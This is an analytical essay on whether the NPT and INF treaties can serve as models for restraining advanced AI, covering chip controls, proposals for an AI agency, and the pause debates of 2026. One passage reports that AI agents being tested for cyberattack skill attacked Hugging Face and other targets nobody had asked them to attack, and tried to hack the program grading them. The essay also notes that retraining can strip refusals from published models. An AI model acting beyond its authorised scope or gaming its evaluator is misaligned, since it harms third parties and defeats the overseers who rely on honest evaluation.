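# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the INF Treaty as precedents for restraining advanced AI

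## The two treaties and what is proposed for AI

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union restrained nuclear weapons through agreements that included the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) of 1987. The NPT, which most of the world has since joined, is meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The INF Treaty, between the two superpowers alone, abolished one class of missile that both already had. Neither treaty stopped the two countries from developing other nuclear weapons. Since 2023, heads of AI companies, researchers and officials have cited nuclear treaties and nuclear inspectors to argue that governments could also restrain advanced AI. The term "advanced AI" here means the most capable current general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that developers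 are trying to build.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk how Washington and Moscow then formed a tacit partnership against that prospect, with serious negotiations in Geneva from 1965. The resulting treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Its main provisions are short enough to list:

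- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a state without the weapon to get it.
- Article II binds every other party not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article III obliges those other parties to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and obliges all parties to export such material only under safeguards.
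- Article IV preserves each party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those able to help others with it to do so.
- Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, with no deadline.
- Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.
- Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and left a conference to settle after 25 years how long the treaty should last.

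The cut-off date in Article IX(3) gives the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China a legal status that no other state can attain. India, which first tested in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995. Robichaud counts 191 signatories and nine countries with nuclear weapons.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use, and the NPT later gave it most of its inspection work. It can inspect and report, but it cannot punish violations. Its 35-member board refers a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions or force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

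### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Each side had to stop making and flight-testing these missiles, destroy its existing ones within three years, and let the other side's inspectors check compliance.

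That last duty was new. Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, notes that no earlier treaty had put American inspectors on Soviet soil or Soviet inspectors on American soil, and that the inspections ran for 13 years. She also shows that the ban was narrow. It did not cover long-range cruise missiles launched from aircraft or ships, or missiles with ranges above 5,500 km, which could cross an ocean.

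The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but it ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States completed its withdrawal after accusing Russia of fielding a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned.

### Arms control, non-proliferation, disarmament

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda (2026) draws lessons from the nuclear record for people who want to verify limits on AI. One is that definitions are really annoying, and critical. Three terms in particular are often confused.

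Arms control is any agreed limit between rivals on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons, whether or not it reduces them. For example, New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and left both with ample means to destroy the other. Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon from spreading to states that do not have it, and is covered by the NPT's first three articles. Disarmament means giving up weapons already held, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six warheads.

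Each treaty fits more than one of these categories. The NPT is a non-proliferation treaty that includes a promise of disarmament. The INF Treaty was disarmament for one class of missile but, relative to the two sides' whole arsenals, arms control. The claim that "nuclear treaties worked" can therefore mean several things, and the evidence for each differs. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, but limits on the great powers are in poor shape. New START expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, leaving the treaty a "hollow shell", as *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) puts it. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House notes that the NPT's own review conference that year ended without consensus, and doubts that the superpowers' method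 of treaty-making can be rebuilt among three nuclear "peers". Advocates of an AI treaty are therefore drawing on an approach whose own practitioners are unsure of its future.

### What a treaty on AI would take hold of

An advanced AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training program sets them by feeding the model text and other data, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error, over trillions of word fragments. For the usual kind of model, this takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment. A model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion fragments, for example, needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit in which the field counts computing work, or compute. A single specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 9,500 years to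 do this. Developers therefore link chips together in data centres, and 100,000 of them would finish in about five weeks.

Most treaty proposals aim at compute because it is harder to hide or move than algorithms or model weights. Algorithms can be shared as text, and a thief can carry a trillion weights on one disk. A hundred thousand chips fill large buildings, use as much electricity as a city and come from very few makers. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, names Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the leading designers and Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer, and thinks a pause could not be enforced without controlling that supply chain. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75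 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5.

People disagree about how visible all this is. Robichaud thought in 2023 that outsiders could locate and observe the necessary clusters of machines. The AI company Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both can be right, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Robichaud also grants that good and bad uses of the machines are hard to tell apart.

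The proposals fall into three groups. The first would apply non-proliferation to hardware by limiting who gets advanced chips, mainly through export controls. The second would ban superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A draft treaty for such a ban already exists. It would prohibit something nobody has yet built, whereas the INF Treaty eliminated missiles already in the field. The third and most modest group would have rivals notify one another of large training runs, so that neither side has to guess what the other is doing.

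### Three ways of using nuclear history

Proposals for AI have most often borrowed the inspectorate. In May 2023 OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This international authority could inspect any project above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. The following month, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke favourably of an agency modelled on the IAEA. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has since suggested a similar body to monitor unsafe projects, paired with a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

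The authority described in OpenAI's memo would be much stronger than the real IAEA, which, as Robichaud points out, cannot impose conditions that a state has not accepted. People who say "an IAEA for AI" may want the agency's actual, modest powers, or they may only want the authority of its name.

People can use a historical case in at least three ways, and an objection to one use may not apply to the others.

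Robichaud draws an analogy between AI in 2023 and nuclear science in the 1930s, when leading scientists could see a potential for harm but did not know what form it would take. Critics say the analogy is poor because AI is a general-purpose technology in private hands.

Citing a precedent makes a much weaker claim, that restraint is possible because rivals have managed it before. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument, observing that countries in fierce rivalry had still limited weapons technology. One genuine case is enough to support the claim, even if missiles and AI models differ in many ways. But a precedent does not establish how likely restraint is, because one agreement, under Reagan and Gorbachev, is little evidence of how often rivals reach them.

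Using a treaty as a blueprint means copying its design. This use needs the most support, because each working part of the original must have a counterpart in the new setting. Copying can succeed. Wasil and colleagues note that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, took the IAEA as its model. But the NPT regime has changed over time, so anyone copying it must choose a version. Robichaud likens the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". The export rules came after India's 1974 test, and the stricter inspections came after inspectors found Iraq's secret programme in 1991. A treaty copied from the 1968 text would lack both of these additions.

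### Why the question sharpened in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a long article on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. It cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification of complex technologies is possible, but added that such regimes "took decades" to build and that AI does not allow that much time. This overstates the time taken by the INF Treaty alone, which Gottemoeller says was shaped and negotiated between 1979 and 1987. But the negotiators had years of earlier arms talks behind them, and Anthropic's worry about speed would still apply if an agreement took eight years.

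The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objected that even with reliable detection, nobody could enforce a pause on a large government that refused it. Goldstein sympathised with the proposal but noted that Anthropic never mentions China in its discussion of how to manage the transition.

Then, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattack broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the attack on 26 August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind about speed, along with recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded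 them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

In his September essay, Amodei calls for three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Only the last is arms control between rival states. He raises the idea of a global agreement but calls it "unlikely" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He would have the democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises this condition because the essay never settles what a lead consists of. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic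 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

The essay also mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969 and in which Washington and Moscow capped their missile launchers while both kept adding warheads. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci would rather build on SALT's assumption that both sides recognised their vulnerability than on talk of a grave Chinese danger. Amodei's plan is awkward in substance as well as tone, because it would deny chips to the very state whose agreement he seeks, whereas under the NPT the superpowers worked together to deny the bomb to third parties.

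The other heads of laboratories quickly agreed with him, at least in public. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call too, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The two governments did agree later that month to hold a dialogue on AI. They had already reached one narrow understanding, in November 2024, that decisions about nuclear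 weapons should not pass to AI.

By November, Amodei had moved on to domestic law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. It describes a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and still combines export controls with talks with China.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed arms-control negotiators and concluded that no US–China treaty on AI will come about on the present course. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to deal with each other directly after an AI disaster that kills people. The Senate is a serious obstacle, though its position can change within a decade.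 It never voted on the second SALT treaty, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, but in May 1988 it approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5.

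## The NPT bargain between states with and without the weapon

Under the NPT, five states kept nuclear weapons and every other state that joined promised never to have them. Argentina's diplomats called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* places their remark among wider complaints from states without the bomb that the text was discriminatory and gave them too little security. Nearly all of those states, including Argentina, joined anyway. A similarly unequal AI treaty would need states without advanced AI to make the same choice, so it matters why states joined the NPT despite its terms.

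### How two rivals wrote one treaty

China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, told President Lyndon Johnson that the United States should try much harder to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders also wanted to stop the spread, mainly because they feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

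At the time, the United States was promoting a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that NATO countries would own and crew together. Its supporters hoped that a share in the fleet would keep West Germans from wanting a bomb of their own. Soviet leaders, whose country had lost more than 20 million people in the war with Germany, feared that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to having a bomb. In August 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and in September the Soviet Union submitted a rival draft to the UN General Assembly. The main difference was that the American draft left room for a joint allied force, which the Soviet draft ruled out.

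Johnson's administration gave up the joint fleet, and by the end of 1966 the negotiators had largely settled what became Articles I and II. The ban on transfer covers any recipient, including a joint fleet. But the articles do not mention weapons that stay in American custody on an ally's soil, so NATO went on stationing American bombs in Europe, and West Germany got a seat on a new NATO committee for nuclear planning. Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in August 1967. They left the article on inspection blank because West Germany and its neighbours wanted their own atomic agency, Euratom, to do the inspecting. They completed that article in January 1968.

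A photograph in Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) shows the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, signing the treaty beside the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 1 July 1968. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later delayed American ratification until the next year, but both governments continued to support the treaty.

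Scholars disagree about what made this partnership possible. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), trace it to trouble inside the two alliances. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, while China had broken with Moscow. Each superpower had learned that an ally with its own bomb stops following its lead. In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet worry about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's gradual approach to strategic parity, which left both sides vulnerable and gave both a reason to stabilise Europe as it was. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different conditions for another such partnership. Coe and Vaynman's account requires leading powers that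 have trouble controlling their allies, while Nuti's requires that those powers be roughly equal and afraid of each other.

### What the others received

H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) sets out the usual account, in which states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it in return for the promise of disarmament and help with civil nuclear technology. The superpowers did not volunteer either of these. Their first drafts of the treaty contained no article on disarmament, and Article VI exists because countries such as Mexico, Sweden and India pressed for it in Geneva.

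A third inducement, protection, is not mentioned in the treaty's text. Robichaud, in Asterisk, writes that the United States offered to protect allies in Europe and Asia that would forgo the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. He calls these arrangements transactional and cites archival work by Jonathan Hunt on bargains made within the alliances in addition to the public one. West Germany, for example, signed in November 1969 but ratified only in 1975, and had American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil throughout. States outside the alliances got much less. In June 1968 the Security Council welcomed a statement by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would seek immediate Council action if anyone threatened a non-nuclear party with nuclear weapons. Each of the three could veto that action, however, and India was not persuaded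 to join the treaty.

The bargain therefore differed from country to country. NATO members gave up the option of building a bomb in return for the protection of American nuclear weapons, while neutral or poor countries gave it up for reactors and a promise to negotiate disarmament. Many countries waited before joining. The treaty had 46 parties at first and 91 by the time of its 1975 review conference, and France and China did not join until 1992.

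### Did the treaty limit the spread of the bomb?

Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear states drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. As Robichaud recounts, McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Only China and Israel had built a bomb by 1973. India followed in 1974 and South Africa later, which made four of the eight. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built one. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, not counting South Africa, which gave its weapons up.

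The forecast was most wrong about Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, the other half of the list. All four could have built the bomb, and three of them had American protection. McNamara's contemporaries mostly treated technical ability as the barrier. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to build a bomb had so far given in to the temptation. That was true, but only three countries had been able to build one by then. Robichaud now counts about two dozen that keep some of the ability as a hedge without building a bomb.

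None of this proves that the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Perhaps the forecasters were too gloomy, and most countries would have kept the option of building a bomb without building one, even if they had signed nothing. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, but a state that never wanted the bomb would have the same record.

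A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the treaty's effect is so hard to isolate. Governments choose whether to join, and their situations differ. Some had no interest in the bomb, so they lost nothing by signing and gained access to civil technology. Others wanted the bomb but signed under pressure from allies or for fear of becoming pariahs, and inspectors then got in their way. In a third group, one government signed and a later government that wanted the bomb found that leaving would be too conspicuous. The treaty made a difference only in the last two groups, and a list of members doesn't show which states belong to them, because a government that wants the bomb has every reason to pretend it doesn't. An ideal experiment would assign membership at random or rerun history without the treaty.

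In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get closer to that experiment. For each country in each year, they used observable characteristics to estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT. They then paired cases that were similar on this estimate and on other variables, but in which only one country was a party to the treaty. If the model accounts for how much a state wanted the bomb, the paired states wanted it about equally, and any remaining difference in behaviour is better evidence of the treaty's effect. A regression on the matched sample gave an annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons of 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, nearly a sixfold difference.

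The main weakness of Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding is that they could match states only on what they could measure, and governments hide a secret wish for the bomb. Their test showed that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of the finding. CSIS accepts the result as the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the causal question. The data are also limited. Very few states have built the bomb, historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and recoding a handful of cases can change a result. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu tabulated, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

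Comparing members with non-members may also miss part of the effect. Coe and Vaynman theorize that the regime combined a cartel with a grand bargain. In their account, the superpowers colluded to coerce the states that would not comply, which was feasible because most states complied voluntarily. Each superpower needed the other's help, partly to share the burden and partly because restraining only its own clients would leave its rival free to take advantage. Coe and Vaynman document this collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT, and test the theory on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially.

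If they are right, pressure also fell on countries that never signed, and a non-member may have forgone the weapon because of the regime. The non-members in Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison would then only imperfectly represent a world without the treaty. Comparing pairs of states also cannot capture a further effect. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux, takes from Coe and Vaynman the point that a state will forgo the weapon more readily if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours too.

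Nuti concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union both put strategic interests ahead of non-proliferation whenever the two conflicted. In Pakistan's case, the United States wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Brands quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, on Pakistan's nuclear programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being".

On this evidence, the treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, though nobody can say with confidence by how many. Alliances and superpower pressure helped a great deal, and an AI treaty that copied the NPT's text without similar support would lack the stronger part of the arrangement.

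### What an NPT for AI would consist of

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and notes that critics often reject such proposals because the two domains differ. They do differ, but the objection is too general to be much use until we know which differences matter to the proposal.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the proposal that follows the NPT most closely. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and check whether states apply them, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. Parties to the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state until the agency found it compliant.

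Belfield would build this in four phases:

1. Chipmakers and their largest customers record every advanced chip in a registry, under a unique identifier. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document each chip's chain of custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips carry security features in hardware, such as a means of verifying their location or limits on how many can work together.
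4. The parties withhold chips from states outside the agency.

He models this on Article III of the NPT, which allows exports of nuclear material only under safeguards. He includes no equivalent of Article IX(3), which permanently fixes which states may have nuclear weapons. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, any state that followed the rules could in principle train the largest models, so the scheme is formally less unequal than the NPT. In practice, the countries that make the chips would hold more power than the rest, because they would decide who had followed the rules.

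*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a wider package. Member states would regulate their own most capable AI systems, share the benefits of safe ones, and jointly stop non-members from undercutting either commitment, mainly through export controls on chips and limits on cloud computing. Sharing the benefits is meant to compensate states for accepting the other two commitments.

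The third proposal, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), has the narrower aim of keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who could use an AI system as a skilled hacker or virologist. Governments would guard advanced chips much as they guard enriched uranium.

All three proposals assume that AI has a scarce input and that the leaders share an interest in limiting its spread. The two that seek members also assume that everyone else will accept what the leaders offer.

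### Whether the scarce input is scarce enough

The manufacture of AI chips is arguably easier to control than that of uranium. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. O'Keefe adds that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the United States and its democratic allies contribute over 90 percent of the supply chain's value. The controls could also be narrow, because Belfield and his co-authors have estimated that top AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A state can't easily stockpile these chips against a future embargo, because new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

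However, it takes far more chips to make an advanced model than to have and use one. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Running it takes about two operations per weight for each word fragment it produces, so an answer of 1,000 fragments needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. The training run used as much computing as 60 billion such answers. The developer needed 100,000 chips, while a user needs only enough to hold the weights in memory, perhaps eight or sixteen.

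This matters mainly because many developers publish their weights. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published theirs, for anyone to download, run and retrain. Publishing lets outside researchers examine a model, and it lets a small country or company use the model without asking a foreign supplier for permission. But Hendrycks and colleagues treat the release of dangerous weights as irreversible proliferation, and they are almost certainly right that it is irreversible. South Africa dismantled its warheads and inspectors confirmed it afterwards, but nobody can recall a file from every disk that holds a copy. Retraining a published model to remove its built-in refusals also takes far less compute than the original training did.

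Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs, let alone the higher levels meant to stop states. An NPT for AI would therefore have to cover weights as well as chips. O'Keefe's proposal does this through security standards for developers and export controls on the weights of models known to be dangerous.

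Defenders of chip controls can reply that published models usually trail the best secret ones, so a state that depends on downloads stays behind the leaders. That lag is a real restriction if the concern is military or economic advantage over a rival. But if the concern is that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the lag only delays when everyone has that capability. A published model that can do this is no less dangerous because a better one exists elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about this second kind of danger, so controls on published weights matter more to their plan than to Belfield's.

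Belfield judged in 2024, from the assessments then available, that some chips were being smuggled past the export controls, but not in significant numbers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) is more concerned. It urges Washington to do more against smuggling to China and warns that lifting controls on other countries would allow "continued large-scale chip smuggling". Nuclear history is partly reassuring. Robichaud thinks the nuclear export barriers held up surprisingly well, even against the network of A. Q. Khan, who sold Pakistan's centrifuge technology abroad. But those barriers had to add cost, delay and risk for only a few determined buyers, because most states were not trying to buy. The market for AI chips is much larger, and nearly everyone in it has a legitimate use for them, so an inspector cannot treat an order as suspicious in itself.

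Belfield acknowledges that his scheme assumes compute and capability will stay linked. He says it would be much less attractive if better algorithms sharply cut the compute needed for training, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many scattered sites.

### China as a leader

Under the NPT, enemies agreed to restrain other states, many of them their own allies. Two of the three AI proposals are instead agreements among allies to restrain outsiders, most importantly their enemy.

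Belfield's proposal needs only a handful of exporters to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, because the United States fears espionage and China is angry about the existing chip controls. O'Keefe also starts with the democratic allies, and says his scheme could at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The comparison is fair, but COCOM is a different precedent from the NPT because it targeted the Soviet Union, which helped write the NPT.

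The difference affects whether the regime can hold. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, each superpower enforced the rules because it could count on the other to do the same. Suppose the United States refuses to sell chips to a country that will not regulate its AI companies. If China then supplies its own chips or free models, an American company loses a sale, the United States loses some influence, and nobody is restrained. Every refusal gives the rival this kind of opening, which the superpowers colluded to prevent.

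How soon this matters depends on Chinese chipmaking. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a total ban on chip sales to China, describes Chinese production as severely constrained and at least a generation behind. If so, the allies could run the regime alone for a few years. But a ban also gives China its strongest reason to catch up, and O'Keefe concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be seriously weaker unless China were a member. Belfield argues that his agreement would be gentler on China than present policy, because China could earn back the access that export controls deny. China might still hesitate to let an agency of American allies decide when it had earned that access.

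Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to the real NPT when they describe China as sharing the American interest in keeping AI weapons from terrorists, much as Moscow shared the American interest in keeping the bomb from third countries. This shared interest is plausible, since an engineered pathogen would harm both countries, but it is more diffuse than the Soviet interest in the 1960s. Soviet leaders were worried about one country in particular and could check whether the treaty text would keep it from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing have no such country in mind today, and a terrorist group cannot sign a treaty. Each government would have to restrict its own companies, including those whose published models earn it goodwill abroad.

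Nuti thinks that parity and mutual vulnerability led the superpowers to agree, a condition that is even harder to meet in AI. American policy aims to preserve a lead, and even Amodei would slow down only as far as that lead allows. A country that expects to stay ahead has less reason to share control of the regime, and the countries behind it have less reason to help keep the ranking as it is.

### What outsiders would want in return

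Under the NPT, most countries gave up something they could do without. The bomb was expensive, dangerous to pursue and useful only for threatening people, and an ally or a norm could often take its place. AI could bring growth, medicines and better public services as well as weapons, so a state that gives up the most capable systems gives up much more and will want more in return.

Belfield's main inducement is the chips themselves, and the penalty is exclusion. O'Keefe suggests offering subsidised use of the best models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local staff, or cash. He wants the receiving states to take the lead in saying what would attract them, partly because many feel that the IAEA's technical help fell short of what the agency promised. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart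 both use this kind of help to encourage states to join.

Some forms of help spread the capability that the treaty is meant to contain. Robichaud describes how American exports of civil nuclear facilities under the original Atoms for Peace programme sped up the spread of plants that could make bomb fuel, and a state can still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon while obeying the NPT. O'Keefe sees the same danger for AI and wants benefits that a state would lose if it broke its word. That condition rules out chips and weights, which the state would still have, but allows access to a model over the internet, which the supplier can switch off. But a government might refuse to run its hospitals or its army on a model that its supplier can switch off.

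CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, recommends reducing other countries' demand for their own computing power by helping them get useful AI applications. It also recommends that the United States keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that prevent those countries from overtaking it in compute. This is sensible from an American standpoint, but to Saudi Arabia it is an offer of partnership on condition of staying behind. Belfield names both Gulf states among those likely to resent limits.

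The Biden administration tried a small version of such a hierarchy in January 2025, when it issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most of the world faced caps, and China and other adversaries got none. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel reports objections from the American chip industry, security analysts, and Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, three NATO members placed below the top tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace still thought tiers were the best available design, provided that partners such as India, Israel and Poland moved up and Washington used chips to strike deals with undecided states.

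The episode is weak evidence against an NPT for AI, because the United States imposed the tiers without negotiating them, whereas states without the bomb wrote parts of the NPT. But the episode suggests that allies notice their rank even when the restriction is mild. The nuclear regime also has ranks beyond the five weapon states, with 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board going to countries with advanced nuclear technology. States have put up with that for decades, perhaps because most of them had no reactors to worry about. They may be less willing to accept ranks in an AI treaty, since nearly all of them use AI.

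The AI proposals also lack a counterpart to the American nuclear guarantee, which arguably did more than access to reactors to keep West Germany and Japan from building nuclear weapons. A leading state could promise to defend others against AI-enabled attacks, or to share its defensive tools first with states that join. Belfield and O'Keefe hardly explore such guarantees, although a worried government might value them more than cheap computing.

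### The leaders' own conduct

Even if all of this could be arranged, the regime would only determine who may join the leaders in building advanced AI, and the leaders could keep building it. The NPT addressed that problem only through Article VI.

Belfield's and O'Keefe's proposals improve on the NPT in one respect, because both would oblige the leading states to regulate their own developers. The obligation would depend on those states' willingness to enforce it at home. O'Keefe worries that they may be lenient with their national champions, and that a government developing AI for its own security would be even harder to hold to the rules. Belfield's final proposal is for the United States and its allies to train the most advanced models together. He thinks this would be safer than leaving the work to rival companies, but development would still continue. To restrain the great powers, Hendrycks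 and colleagues rely on the threat that rivals would sabotage a dangerous project, not on non-proliferation.

Much of the alarm in 2026 has been about the leaders in AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, an American company with lawful access to its chips. The Secure Chips Agreement would have let OpenAI keep buying chips as long as the US government's rules passed inspection.

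## The NPT's promise to disarm and the arsenals that grew after it

The NPT required the states without nuclear weapons to open talks with the IAEA on inspections within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring an inspection agreement into force within 18 months of starting those talks. The states with nuclear weapons made their promise in Article VI, which is one sentence long. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. The parties also promise to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would also cover conventional forces.

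The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), sets no number of warheads that any country must give up and no deadline for giving them up. Its phrase "early date" applies only to ending the arms race. It also names no body to judge whether a government is negotiating in good faith. The parties can meet every five years to review the treaty, but by custom they adopt conclusions only by consensus, so a government can block criticism of itself.

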